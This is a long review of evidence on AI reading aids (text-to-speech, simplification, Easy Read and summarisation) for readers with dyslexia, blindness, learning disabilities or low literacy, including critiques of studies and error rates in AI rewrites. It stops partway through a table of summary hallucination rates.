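A reading tool can pronounce every word correctly and still make a page hard to follow. Suppose a chart has a row for each medicine and columns for morning and evening. A tool that reads it straight through will say "Medicine, morning, evening, water tablet, one, none, heart tablet, one, two". The listener has to remember the order of the columns to know when to take two heart tablets. If the file marks the chart as a table, a screen reader can announce "evening" before the "two". Text from a photograph often lacks these marks. Similarly, a screen reader can jump to a heading only if the file labels it as one, even if its large bold type makes it look like a heading.

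*Paper2Audio* (Golden, 2026), a product announcement for a reading app, notes that traditional tools often read out headers, footers and page numbers, which can interrupt a sentence that continues onto the next page. The app skips these, along with citations, and rewrites equations and symbols for listening. This should make a textbook much more pleasant to hear. But the header of an official letter may contain the reference number that the listener needs for a phone call, so a tool that skips text should let the user hear it on request.

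### Whether speech improves comprehension

The most direct summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Wood, Moxley and colleagues (2018), *Does Use of Text-to-Speech and Related Read-Aloud Tools Improve Reading Comprehension*. It pooled 22 studies of students with reading disabilities and found an average effect of d = 0.35 on reading comprehension, where

d = (average score with speech − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

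On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the gain would be about 5 points. The average student who heard the text read aloud would score higher than about 64% of students who did not. If researchers picked one student from each group at random, the one who heard the text would score higher about 60% of the time. The gain is useful, but many students would notice little difference.

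The 22 studies included human readers and recordings as well as synthetic voices, so 0.35 does not measure the effect of software alone. According to *My child struggles to understand what she's reading*, an article from the speech-therapy practice Banter Speech, Wood and colleagues acknowledged limits including the small number of studies, the variety of tools and the lack of controls for placebo effects. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014), covered 19 studies in which pupils heard a test read aloud. Reading scores rose by 0.56 standard deviations among pupils with disabilities. Pupils without disabilities also improved, so some of that gain may be unrelated to poor decoding.

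For people without a learning disability, adding speech to print makes little difference to comprehension. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, pooled 30 studies with 1,945 participants and excluded anyone with a learning disability. The overall effect was g = 0.18 (g is d with a small correction for sample size). Nearly all the benefit came from studies in which the experimenter controlled how fast the text appeared, where the effect was 0.41. When people read at their own speed, as they would at home, it was 0.06 and could easily have been zero. Weak readers without a diagnosis seemed to gain more, but too few studies included them to give a reliable average.

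### Results for children with dyslexia

Trials of text-to-speech with dyslexic pupils have had mixed results. In *Impact of text-to-speech features on the reading comprehension of children* (2023), Keelor, Creaghead and colleagues compared five conditions among children aged 8 to 12 with reading and language difficulties. The children read silently, read aloud, listened without the text, or followed the text as software read it aloud, with or without highlighting each word. They understood more with either version of text-to-speech than when they read silently. Highlighting made no significant difference, although many reading apps promote it. Children with dyslexia alone gained more from text-to-speech than those who also had a language impairment, as the simple view of reading predicts.

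Bonifacci, Colombini and colleagues (2022), in *Text-to-speech applications to reduce mind wandering in students with dyslexia*, found a similar result with Italian-speaking children aged 8 to 13. Both the 20 children with dyslexia and the 50 typical readers understood more with text-to-speech than when they read silently, and their minds wandered less.

*The effects of text-to-speech on reading comprehension in junior high school students* (Chen, Hung and Jian, 2026) tracked students' eye movements in Taiwan. Students with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and reading difficulties understood significantly more with text-to-speech than when reading silently. Students with dyslexia understood as much as they did in silence, but finished faster and with less effort. Typical readers did not benefit, and the voice disrupted their normal eye movements. The ADHD result suggests that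 a voice can help readers by holding their attention as well as by decoding the words for them.

A fourth study, *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension*, found that audio did not improve comprehension or speed for secondary school students with dyslexia. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on open questions without audio and 0.55 with it, and their reading time rose from 2.2 to 3.1 minutes. Scores for students without dyslexia rose from 0.56 to 0.73 with audio. The two groups scored the same without audio, so these students with dyslexia had no comprehension deficit that audio could reduce.

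Age may explain part of the difference in results. The two studies with clear gains tested children aged 13 or younger. The two without clear gains tested secondary students, who may have learned to understand a text by reading it slowly. For them, speech may mainly save time and effort, which a comprehension score does not measure. This remains a guess, because most of the studies are small and they also differ in language, script and test.

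### Why speech does not close the whole gap

*A meta-analytic review of comprehension deficits in students with dyslexia* (Georgiou, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) compared students with dyslexia aged 6 to 17 with classmates of the same age. Across 76 studies, those with dyslexia were 1.43 standard deviations behind in reading comprehension. In the 14 studies that tested listening, they were 0.43 standard deviations behind. If scores are normally distributed, the average student with dyslexia would be at about the 8th percentile for reading and the 33rd for listening.

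If perfect text-to-speech let these students understand a text as well as they understand spoken language, it would remove 1.00 of the 1.43 gap, or about 70%. The remaining 0.43 comes from weaker language skills.

The actual gain of 0.35 is about a third of that possible 1.00. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses covered different students, and Wood and colleagues included reading disabilities other than dyslexia. But the gap is large enough to suggest that poor decoders do not get the full benefit of their listening ability when software reads a text to them. Some of the children may have been unused to the tool or unable to keep up with it.

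How pupils use text-to-speech also seems to matter. Digital Promise's *When Text-to-Speech Helps in Math—and When It Does Not* (2026) analysed a maths question from a US national test of eighth-graders. Among the weakest pupils who used text-to-speech, those who listened to the question for longer were more often right. In the next group up, those who kept turning the voice on and off were more often wrong. These are associations, and confused pupils may press the button more. Only 7% of about 26,000 test takers used text-to-speech, according to Education Week (2026).

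### More natural voices

A pleasant voice may at least lead more pupils to listen. In the largest experiment, Zearn, an online maths programme for schools, randomly assigned 58,000 pupils in grades 1 to 8 to its old browser voice or to one of three more natural voices from Amazon. Pupils with the new voices used the audio 20% more often and showed statistically significant improvements in the time they took and the help they needed, according to AWS's *Zearn boosts math accessibility with Amazon Polly’s AI-powered text-to-speech*. The differences were larger in grades 1 to 5.

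The post is good evidence that children prefer the new voices, but weak evidence that they understand more. It claims that the voices improve comprehension but reports no comprehension test, and it gives no figures for time or help. Zearn's head of communications wrote it for the blog of the company that sells the voices. In Clinton-Lisell's meta-analysis, human and computer voices led to about the same comprehension, even though many of the computer voices were old. A more natural voice could also make errors harder to notice, since a wrong dose sounds more convincing in a confident human tone.

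### From children to adults

Nearly all the evidence on speech and reading disability comes from children and teenagers. *Bridging the Gap in Adult Dyslexia Research* notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to adults with dyslexia. The effect of 0.35 may not apply to them. Georgiou and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put the reading comprehension deficit of dyslexic adults at 0.72, half the figure for students, which leaves less room for improvement. But adults may listen better. In *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language*, listening comprehension was the only task on which dyslexic adults did not differ significantly from others. They still scored slightly lower, and they had to read the questions.

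These results are harder to extend to adults with low literacy. Clinton-Lisell's review includes many adults, but most were college students. The closest comparison is with the children in Keelor and colleagues' study who had both reading and language difficulties. They gained less from speech than children with dyslexia alone, and adults with low literacy may well gain less too. But these adults have decades of experience with spoken language, and the texts they need to read, such as a letter about rent, are very different from a child's school passage. A direct trial would need to use documents these adults receive.

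### Listening speed and the cost of hearing text in order

For blind people, the main question is how quickly and flexibly they can use speech, rather than whether it helps. Practised listeners can follow a synthetic voice much faster than normal speech, which runs at about 4 to 6 syllables a second. *Ultra-fast speech comprehension in blind subjects engages primary visual cortex* used German sentences spoken by a screen reader's voice and compressed to 16 syllables a second. At an average of 1.5 syllables a word, which is typical of English, that would be 640 words a minute. *Talk like me*, a study of voice assistants for older people, puts the limit for comfortable listening at about 300 words a minute.

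In a related experiment, *Network Modeling for Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (fMRI) Signals*, people who had lost their sight later in life heard ten-word sentences at this speed and repeated what they could. The best listener repeated 93% of the words and the worst repeated none, while every sighted listener repeated less than 16%. *Experience-Related Structural Changes of Degenerated Occipital White Matter in Late-Blind Humans* reports averages of 51% for late-blind and 11% for sighted listeners, and attributes the blind group's wide range to differences in training. The researchers excluded one highly trained sighted person from the comparison as an outlier, which also suggests that practice matters more than blindness. Someone who lost their sight last year shouldn't expect to listen at this speed. Repeating a sentence is also easier than understanding a tax letter, and these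 experiments don't show what speeds people choose in daily life.

The other disadvantage of listening, at any speed, is that the words arrive in a fixed order. A sighted reader who reaches "unless the second condition applies" can glance back to find that condition, while a listener has to remember it or stop and search. In an earlier meta-analysis cited by Clinton-Lisell, people understood more when they read at their own pace than when they listened at a fixed one, but there was no reliable difference when both were at a fixed pace. This suggests that losing control of the pace harms comprehension more than hearing the words instead of seeing them.

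Pause and replay buttons give some of that control back, but people don't always use them. Clinton-Lisell mentions studies in which participants with audio went back over the material less often than those with print alone. Bonifacci and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults' minds wandered more when they only listened than when they read, with or without audio. Those adults could see, and experienced screen-reader users may concentrate better. Screen-reader users can also move back through the text with commands, and those who read braille can check a figure in braille.

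## Rewriting text in simpler words

Simplification changes the hard words and long sentences that text-to-speech would read aloud unchanged. Early programs used rules to split long sentences and swapped rare words for common ones. A language model rewrites a whole passage at once and can explain a term or put the points in a clearer order. In the largest trial, such rewriting helped general readers a little on average, and much more with medical research. The evidence for people with dyslexia or low literacy is far weaker.

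### How Google's system simplifies a text

Anyone can ask a chatbot for simpler wording, but the result depends on the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google automated the search for a prompt that would simplify text with as little loss of meaning as possible. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) distinguishes such simplification from explaining a text, which often adds information.

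Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites the passage, and Gemini Ultra rates the readability of the new version from 1 to 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compares the new version with the original. It splits the original into separate claims and looks for the words in the new version that express each one. It also lists any claims in the new version that are not in the original.

A rewritten text can be unfaithful to the original by leaving something out (omission), inventing something (addition) or changing something (distortion). Google's checker divides these into eight types of error and weights each by how serious the researchers judged it to be. The examples in the table are invented and refer to a letter that reads "You must return the form by 3 May or your housing payment may stop, unless you are in hospital."

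| Type | Error | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A whole claim is missing | 2 | The hospital exception is gone |
| Omission | A detail is missing | 1 | "Your payment may stop" |
| Omission | A nuance is missing | 2 | "Please return the form" |
| Addition | A false statement | 4 | "You can return the form by email" |
| Addition | An off-topic statement | 1 | "May has 31 days" |
| Distortion | A fact is now wrong | 4 | "By 13 May" |
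| Distortion | A large change of meaning | 3 | "Your payment may be late" |
| Distortion | A small change of meaning | 1 | "Your rent payment may stop" |

A true and relevant addition costs nothing, so the model is free to explain a hard word. The system then scores each prompt across a set of texts:

prompt score = mean readability − mean (sum of error weights / 10)

Suppose one prompt produces a complete version of the letter with a readability of 7. Its score for that letter is 7 − 0 = 7. Another prompt produces a shorter version that leaves out the hospital exception and has a readability of 8. Its score is 8 − 2/10 = 7.8, so the incomplete version scores higher. One extra point of readability would even outweigh two wrong facts, which together lower the score by only 0.8.

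Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro analyzed the results and generated a revised prompt for the next round. This cycle ran for 824 rounds on 123 short texts, until the scores stopped improving. The researchers then chose the final prompt by hand from the best ones, so they could reject any that scored well by cutting too much. A scoring rule for official letters would need a much heavier penalty for a wrong date or an omitted exception.

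Google released the system in May 2025 as a feature called Simplify in its iPhone app. The user selects a passage on a web page and taps an icon to see a simpler version without leaving the page.

### What a reading grade measures

Google built its own readability rater because the standard formulas are crude. The best-known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

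The result is a US school grade, so a text at grade 8 should suit a pupil of about 13. A related formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses the same two ratios, but higher scores mean easier text.

These formulas measure only the length of sentences and words. "Take the tablets before food" and "Take the tablets after food" both score grade 2.9, and a short legal word such as "writ" counts as easier than "banana". A program can therefore lower the grade by splitting sentences and deleting long words, even if the result is unclear or untrue. Guidroz and colleagues note that changes in the Flesch–Kincaid grade only loosely match people's ratings of how easy a text is.

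Many simplification tools are supported only by automatic scores. Färber and colleagues tested their system, SimplifyMyText, on sentences from Wikipedia but did not test the results with readers. The system lets users choose an audience, but with GPT-4o, the versions for scientists averaged a grade level of 6.3 and those for the general public averaged 6.2. Either the setting made little difference to the text or the grade-level measure did not detect the difference.

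Texts that human experts write for disabled readers are often above the recommended reading grades. *Beyond Readability Metrics* (Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 documents with the plain-language versions that four US advocacy organisations had made of them. Published guidelines recommend grades between 3 and 8. The plain versions averaged grade 10.2, down from 14.7 for the originals, and only 10 of the 33 reached grade 8 or lower. Staff who wrote such documents nevertheless described them as successful, citing feedback from the people they serve.

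Kumar and colleagues conclude that the guidelines may overlook important features of a document, such as legal terms that the writer has to keep and explain. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the intended readers understood the documents, which may be too hard for some of them. The grades may also be too high, because the researchers' software may have lost the layout and treated bulleted lists as very long sentences. It counted no headings in the documents and an average of 625 words per paragraph for one organisation.

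### The Google trial

Google then tested its system on people. The trial had 4,563 participants, according to the paper, although its tables add up to 4,813. It used 31 short passages from biomedical articles, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. Each participant read the four to seven passages on one subject and answered two multiple-choice questions about each. The researchers assigned people at random to one of six arms:

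| | Text visible during the questions | Text hidden during the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm 1 | Arm 4 |
| Simplified | Arm 2 | Arm 5 |
| Both versions | Arm 3 | Arm 6 |

With the text visible, people answered 44.3% of questions correctly after reading the original and 48.2% after reading the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). When the text was hidden, scores fell by up to about nine points for both versions, but simplification still raised them by about four points.

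The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. Guidroz and colleagues list no gain for biology or literature. Simplification tended to help most with questions that few people could answer from the original text, and many of the biomedical questions were this hard.

Readers of the simplified text still got about half the questions wrong. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. If people either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 30% of the answers with the original and 35% with the simplified version. The participants were paid survey-takers with a reason to hurry, so motivated readers would probably do better. The incentive to hurry applied to all six arms, so it does not explain the difference between them.

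Readers' confidence also rose, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, even in subjects where accuracy barely changed. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

The biggest gain on any question was 38 points, for a passage about a disease that combines scarring of the lungs with emphysema. The simplified version explains both terms, and more people could then say what happens to the lungs. But it also changes "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify the disease more often, to "becoming more common". The test could not have revealed this mistake because its only question about the passage concerned the lungs. A comprehension test measures whether people understood the version they read, so they can score well on a clear text that is partly wrong. On some other questions, people did worse after simplification, and the researchers could not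 tell whether distortions or chance caused this.

The participants were also unlike the people who most need simpler text. All had to be native English speakers or use English as their primary language, and the researchers did not select anyone for a disability or low literacy. About 46% had a college degree, and 86% were very or extremely confident in their English. Only 3% had left school without a diploma or preferred not to state their education. The OECD's finding that about a quarter of adults read at Level 1 or below suggests that some weak readers took part, but the researchers did not report separate results for them.

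The passages were short because, in an earlier pilot, people given long texts searched for the answers instead of reading the whole text. A six-page benefits letter adds another problem, because the reader must first find the part that applies. Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer errors, but better rewriting alone would still leave it unclear how much weak readers gain.

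### Rewriting for readers with dyslexia

According to the simple view of reading, simpler wording should help people with dyslexia only a little, because they usually understand a word once they have decoded it. It could still help them by using words that are easier to decode. Madjidi and Crick (2024) describe a system built to do this in *Towards Inclusive Reading*. They trained language models on texts that online workers had rewritten for dyslexic readers, then replaced difficult words using a dictionary of about 15,000 entries. For example, "virtuosic performance" became "skilled performance". They used a second list to replace words that contain easily confused letters, such as "abdominal".

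Fourteen students with dyslexia read three pairs of passages aloud, each pair consisting of an original and a rewritten version. The first seven students did not benefit. Their individual results in the paper give these averages:

| First seven students | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 3) | 2.04 | 1.75 |
| Difficulty rating (1 = very easy, 5 = very difficult) | 2.24 | 2.69 |
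| Reading time per passage | 47 seconds | 47 seconds |

Madjidi and Crick then used shorter sentences and simpler words, and the next seven students generally finished the rewritten passages faster. Their comprehension scores and difficulty ratings did not consistently improve. The researchers had trained the second version on summarised passages, so the students may have been quicker because there was less to read. Some preferred the originals because they found them more engaging. All fourteen students agreed on wider line spacing, which needs no AI. With so few students, the results cannot rule out a useful benefit from rewriting, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

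Another project judged simplified text by readability scores rather than by testing it with readers. Bhojwani, Kain and Xu (2026), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o*, had GPT-4o summarise about 2,000 news articles in short sentences and common words. If a summary scored below 90 for Flesch Reading Ease (very easy prose), the program asked for a simpler one, up to a maximum of four attempts. Most summaries reached the target. Those that needed three or four attempts tended to drift further from the articles' meaning, and Bhojwani and colleagues recommend stopping after two rounds.

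That advice is based on a score that gives equal weight to readability and to similarity with summaries the researchers wrote themselves. The formula produces 0.88 for the paper's own example, but the highest score reported for any article is 0.73, so either the figures or the formula is wrong. Bhojwani and colleagues acknowledge that a readability score of 90 has no proven connection with dyslexia, because a text that scores as easy can still contain words that are hard to decode.

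An alternative to rewriting is to keep the wording and mark the important parts. *Let AI Read First* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to put names, dates and numbers in bold, highlight key sentences and underline unusual points. The prompt included an instruction not to change any words. A program can check exactly whether the words have changed by removing the formatting and comparing the result with the original. There is no equally simple test for a rewrite, because every sentence may differ from the original.

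Zhao and colleagues recruited 150 adults online. All of them had a dyslexia diagnosis, were waiting for one or strongly suspected they had dyslexia. Everyone read the same 338-word article about an Egyptian pyramid, and the analysis included 148 participants. One group saw plain text, another saw text with the AI's markings, and a third used Bionic Reading, a tool that bolds the first letters of each word.

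| Measure | Plain text | Bionic Reading | AI markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found both correct statements out of six | 64.7% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| Details reported (score out of 10) | 5.51 | 4.96 | 5.87 |
| Recall questions correct (out of 6) | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.71 |
| Average reading time | 118 seconds | 123 seconds | 118 seconds |

These results only weakly support the paper's claim that the method is effective. The paper reports no significance test for the comprehension figures in the first row (35 of 48 people with AI markings and 33 of 51 with plain text), and the gap could easily be due to chance. Only the score for details differed significantly across the three groups, and its widest gap was between AI markings and Bionic Reading. Recall and reading time did not differ significantly. No group saw random highlighting, so any benefit might have come from colour on the page rather than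 from the AI's choice of what to mark. Readers who concentrate on the highlighted sentences may also skip an exception that the AI left unmarked.

Researchers at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia have combined simplified explanations, summaries, glossaries, highlighting and visual aids such as reading rulers in one platform. According to *Swinburne AI reading tool boosts support for dyslexia* (Lagonsin, 2026), users understood more, especially when reading complex texts, and relied less on text-to-speech. An earlier user study found that no single feature helped everyone.

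This fits the evidence that readers with dyslexia differ widely, but Lagonsin's article gives no scores or number of participants. Even with those figures, a test of the whole platform could not show how much the simplified wording contributed. *DysLexLens* (Rezazadegan, Kia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same team that month, analyses Reddit posts by AI users with dyslexia and does not test the platform.

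### Adults with low literacy

The simple view predicts a larger benefit for adults with low literacy, but trials that recruit these adults and give them AI-simplified text are very hard to find. Tests of rewritten discharge notes and scan reports at least use documents that matter in daily life. The Google trial found larger gains on harder questions, which is encouraging, but gains on questions that most people find hard may not carry over to readers who struggle with most texts.

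Simplification can also make a text longer. The lung passage grew from 90 words to 115, mainly because the new version explains its medical terms. The explanations help someone who reads quickly but does not know the word "fibrosis". But an adult who decodes slowly has 25 more words to get through, and may do better hearing the simplified version read aloud.

Research with another group shows that changes that seem helpful may not work. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Fajardo and colleagues in which using more common words or adding linking words such as "because" did not reliably help readers with intellectual disabilities draw conclusions from a text.

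### Easy Read

Easy Read is a format for people with learning disabilities. In Britain, "learning disability" means what most other countries call intellectual disability, and does not include dyslexia. The Greater London Authority's *What is Easy Read?* describes a format simpler than plain language, with easy words, short sentences and a picture for each sentence. The writer explains any difficult term that has to stay. These features can also help people who have low literacy or are reading in a second language.

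People with learning disabilities helped to create the Easy Read format, according to Disability Equality Scotland's *Our Easy Read Standards Project*. A British working group that began in 2024 has been testing a common set of standards. The European standards come from Inclusion Europe, an organisation representing people with intellectual disabilities and their families. These standards are more than twenty years old and available in 19 languages.

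Good practice includes asking the intended readers to test a draft. Gross explains in *Plain Language* that people with intellectual disabilities can lose the right to vote, or be placed under a guardianship they do not want, when others treat a failure to understand as proof that they are incapable. So reviewers need to trust the group before they will admit that a sentence makes no sense to them.

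Readers value Easy Read, but it is uncertain whether the format improves understanding. *Easy Read Health Information for people with Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found limited evidence that it is effective, mostly from low-quality research. Writers also applied the guidance inconsistently. There is therefore no well-tested human standard against which to judge AI versions.

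### The dispute over AI-generated Easy Read

The first argument for AI is that there is so little Easy Read. Swindon Borough Council's *Simply Readable, an AI easy-read solution* (2025) describes the traditional process as too slow and costly to sustain, so the English council built its own AI tool. Photosymbols, a British company, worked with people with learning disabilities on a similar product, EasyMaker. The company says Easy Read versions often appear weeks or months after the original, according to THIIS's *AI-powered reading tool created in collaboration with people with learning disabilities launches*. A version that arrives after the deadline for replying is of little use.

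Rylin Rodgers, Microsoft's director of disability policy, argues in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material* that a printed Easy Read leaflet offers one explanation, while a chatbot can answer a question such as "What does 'means-tested' mean?" and give an example. Rodgers acknowledges that some disability organisations reject these tools altogether, and calls human review "nonnegotiable". The argument about follow-up questions is strong, though Microsoft sells the chatbot that the article recommends.

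The article ends with an Easy Read version that Rodgers generated with AI, which distorts some of the content and omits some. In the original, a European law requires product instructions and documentation to be understandable, but in the Easy Read version the law covers "information" in general. The Easy Read version also leaves out the organisations that oppose AI, so someone who reads only this version will not learn that other disabled people object to the method used to write it.

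One opponent is the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US group run by and for autistic adults, which is "very worried" about people using AI to translate texts into plain language. According to Kumar and colleagues, the group objects that AI can change the meaning or leave out important details, and that the result may look simpler while being less accurate or harder to use.

Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify 12 documents, using a prompt based on guidelines from disability organisations. Five professional plain-language writers reviewed the results. They found undefined terms in 92% of the documents, inaccuracies in 42%, unsuitable structure in 33% and lost information in 25%. None of the 54 technical terms that needed a definition had one. In the worst example, a bill defined a form of murder as a killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another and evincing a depraved mind". The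 simplified version reads "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more".

These percentages come from a small set of documents, many about law or policy, and from a model that is now old. A newer model might define its terms if asked. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Accessibility Illusion* (2025) reports a similar problem with GPT-4, whose results did not reliably improve when prompts were written with accessibility in mind. One organisation in the study by Kumar and colleagues stopped using AI because checking its drafts took more effort than the drafts saved. Others still use it for first drafts, though getting one sometimes takes five or six attempts.

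AI may also replace people who work on Easy Read texts. In *We want to understand the world we live in*, Šveřepa and El Amrani of Inclusion Europe, where El Amrani has edited easy-to-read texts for more than 15 years, expect AI to improve and to reduce the number of jobs creating these texts. They also expect it to produce many more texts that need a reviewer. They complain that organisations were mislabelling documents as easy to read even before AI. Some of these documents had short lines and the official logo but followed few of the rules. AI makes such imitations easier to produce, so the label will mean less unless it includes who reviewed the text.

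Much of the dispute depends on what would exist without the AI version. A council that replaces its reviewers with a chatbot will probably make its Easy Read worse. If a council would otherwise publish no Easy Read, a reviewed AI draft is an improvement, but an unreviewed one could leave people confident about something false. People with learning disabilities can judge whether the draft makes sense to them, and someone who fully understands the original also has to confirm that the meaning is the same. One of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied makes that comparison easier by copying the original text beneath the simplified version.

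## Shortening text into a summary

A summary saves time by leaving things out, which helps people who read slowly or have to listen to a document from start to finish. But the reader has to rely on a program to select what can be left out. In tests from 2025 and 2026, widely used AI models added unsupported information to between 3% and 21% of their summaries. The tests did not count missing conditions or exceptions, which are harder to detect.

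### Selecting sentences or writing new ones

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the original. A typical one gives each sentence a score, for example for how many of the document's frequent words it contains, and keeps the highest-scoring sentences until it reaches the length limit. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, and this is what a chatbot normally does. Take this invented notice from a swimming pool:

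"The pool will close for repairs on 4 June. It should reopen on 20 June. Members may swim at Park Road during the repairs. This does not apply to family cards."

An extractive summary might keep the first and third sentences. Both are accurate, but a family that relies on them will go to Park Road and be turned away. An abstractive summary might be "The pool is shut from 4 to 20 June, but members can swim at Park Road." It includes one more fact and reads better, but it omits the family-card exception and turns "should reopen" into a firm date.

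Abstractive tools, which summarize in new sentences, can also invent information. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites the first large study of this problem, in which over 30% of abstractive summaries contained something the source did not support. The standard score at the time, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, did not distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

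Both kinds of program have to guess what matters. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking summaries of hospital records, splits the problem into how important each sentence is and whether the summary covers it:

omissions = (the K most important sentences) ∩ (sentences the summary does not cover)

It estimates importance from what clinicians included in earlier summaries. A chatbot given only a pool notice and the words "summarise this" has no such record of what this reader needs, so it can only go by what usually matters in such notices. The family-card rule looks unimportant because it affects few members, but for those members it is the most important line. Adding "I have a family card" to the request would probably keep the rule in the summary, but only a reader who suspects that such a rule exists would think to add this.

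### How much listening time a summary saves

A 2,000-word document takes about 13 minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, and a 150-word summary takes one minute. At 300 words a minute, roughly the limit for comfortable listening, the document takes just under seven minutes and the summary takes 30 seconds.

A summary can save time even for people who often go on to the full text. If someone hears the summary and then the whole document in a share q of cases, the average time in minutes is

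1 + 13.3 × q

For a listener who plays the full document half the time, that is 7.7 minutes. The summary wastes time overall only if the listener needs the full text more than about 92% of the time. Summaries are therefore well suited to deciding which documents to play in full. Relying on the summary alone saves more time, but the listener misses whatever it leaves out.

### Restaurant reviews for screen-reader users

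Sunkara, Prakash and colleagues (2025) began *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* by interviewing 30 blind people about restaurant reviews. Twenty-six struggled with the volume and repetition, and 17 often gave up after the first few reviews because listening tired them. Most of the 30 wanted the reviews grouped by topic.

The team then built QuickCue, a browser extension for Google Maps. GPT-4 labels each review by topic (food, service, price, ambience or hygiene) and as positive or negative. It then writes a short summary for each of the ten combinations, such as complaints about service. The original reviews are one menu level below the summaries.

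Ten blind people compared restaurants with QuickCue and with their usual screen reader alone. With QuickCue, their average usability rating rose from 63 to 81.5 out of 100, and their workload rating fell from 62 to 38, where lower is better. These are large differences for such a small group. But the study doesn't report how much time people saved or how well they understood the reviews, so its results don't fully support one participant's remark that the summaries let people "listen less and learn more."

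Human judges gave the summaries an average of 7.9 out of 10 for factual accuracy, mostly taking marks off for missing information. In one case, some reviewers liked a dish because it was spicy and others because it was not, but the summary mentioned only the second view. In a test of 50 reviews, about a fifth of the labels GPT-4 assigned were wrong.

Some participants listened only to the summaries, although they could reach the reviews with one keystroke. One said, "I will not at all listen to the reviews." Relying on summaries alone is reasonable when choosing a restaurant, because the worst outcome is usually a poor meal.

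### Answers compared with whole documents

*Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what 16 blind and low-vision people learned from exploring two invented worlds, each described in 25 linked documents. For one world, participants read the documents with their own screen reader and explored diagrams by touch. For the other, they questioned a chatbot, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that answered from the documents.

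Participants covered an average of 11.4 documents when reading and 9.3 with the chatbot. When they described each world afterwards, they recalled more and made fewer mistakes about the one they had read about. They were also better at applying what they had learned from reading, although many believed the opposite. The researchers saw no invented or wrong answers from the chatbot, so false information does not explain the difference. Participants did not know what else was there, and one said of the chatbot, "I didn't know what questions to ask it."

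The researchers made raised 3D-printed diagrams for the reading condition, which gave it an advantage that an ordinary letter would not have. The counting rule may also exaggerate the gap in coverage, since a document counted as visited through the chatbot only if an answer included the equivalent of at least five consecutive sentences from it. Neither problem explains the extra mistakes very well. The chatbot was better for finding a particular fact and for connecting information from different documents.

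### Readers with dyslexia or low literacy

Few studies test summaries with people who have dyslexia, and even fewer test them with low-literacy adults. A11y Paradise, a website on accessibility research, describes a review of about 100 computing papers on reading support, of which 28 dealt with dyslexia and fewer than five with low literacy. The review covered only one publisher's library, so it would have missed work in education journals.

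Some studies of summaries for dyslexic readers don't test whether those readers understand more. Bhojwani and colleagues scored their summaries by computer. *Speed Reading Tool Powered by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that students read much more efficiently with its summaries, but almost anyone takes less time to read a shorter text.

*Beyond Simplification* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that comes closest to a proper test. Dyslexic adults read one of six versions of an exam-style text and answered questions about it. The pilot used two texts, with 20 readers for each version. The versions included the original and those produced by a commercial chatbot for dyslexic readers, an older simplification program and the researchers' own system, DFT-GEN, which protects names, numbers and instructions and improves the layout. The table averages the results for the two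 texts.

| Version | Time | Correct answers | Effort (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 293 seconds | 69% | 6.4 |
| Commercial chatbot | 94 seconds | 60% | 1.5 |
| Older simplification program | 68 seconds | 20% | 6.8 |
| DFT-GEN | 168 seconds | 95% | 1.3 |

The commercial chatbot and the older program both lost information needed to answer the questions, though none of these tools is purely a summariser. People read the chatbot's version in a third of the time and found it easy, but they answered fewer questions correctly than those who struggled through the original. Scores were 14 percentage points lower for one text and 4 points lower for the other, and the smaller drop could be chance. DFT-GEN's designers tested it themselves on only two texts, so its excellent results need repeating elsewhere.

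A shorter text isn't always easier to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short AI summaries of scientific papers could be harder to read than the papers' own abstracts. An adult with low literacy may find a dense sentence full of long words harder than a page of plain language.

### How often summaries contain unsupported statements

The best-known test for hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support, comes from Vectara, which sells software for detecting them. A tougher version, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and sport. Each model must summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only information from the article. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

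Vectara also helped to develop FaithJudge, which gives an AI judge examples of summaries with their errors marked. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for older models. The March 2026 figures in the table are second-hand, from Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026).

| Model | Test | Summaries with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Vectara, late 2025 | 3.3% |
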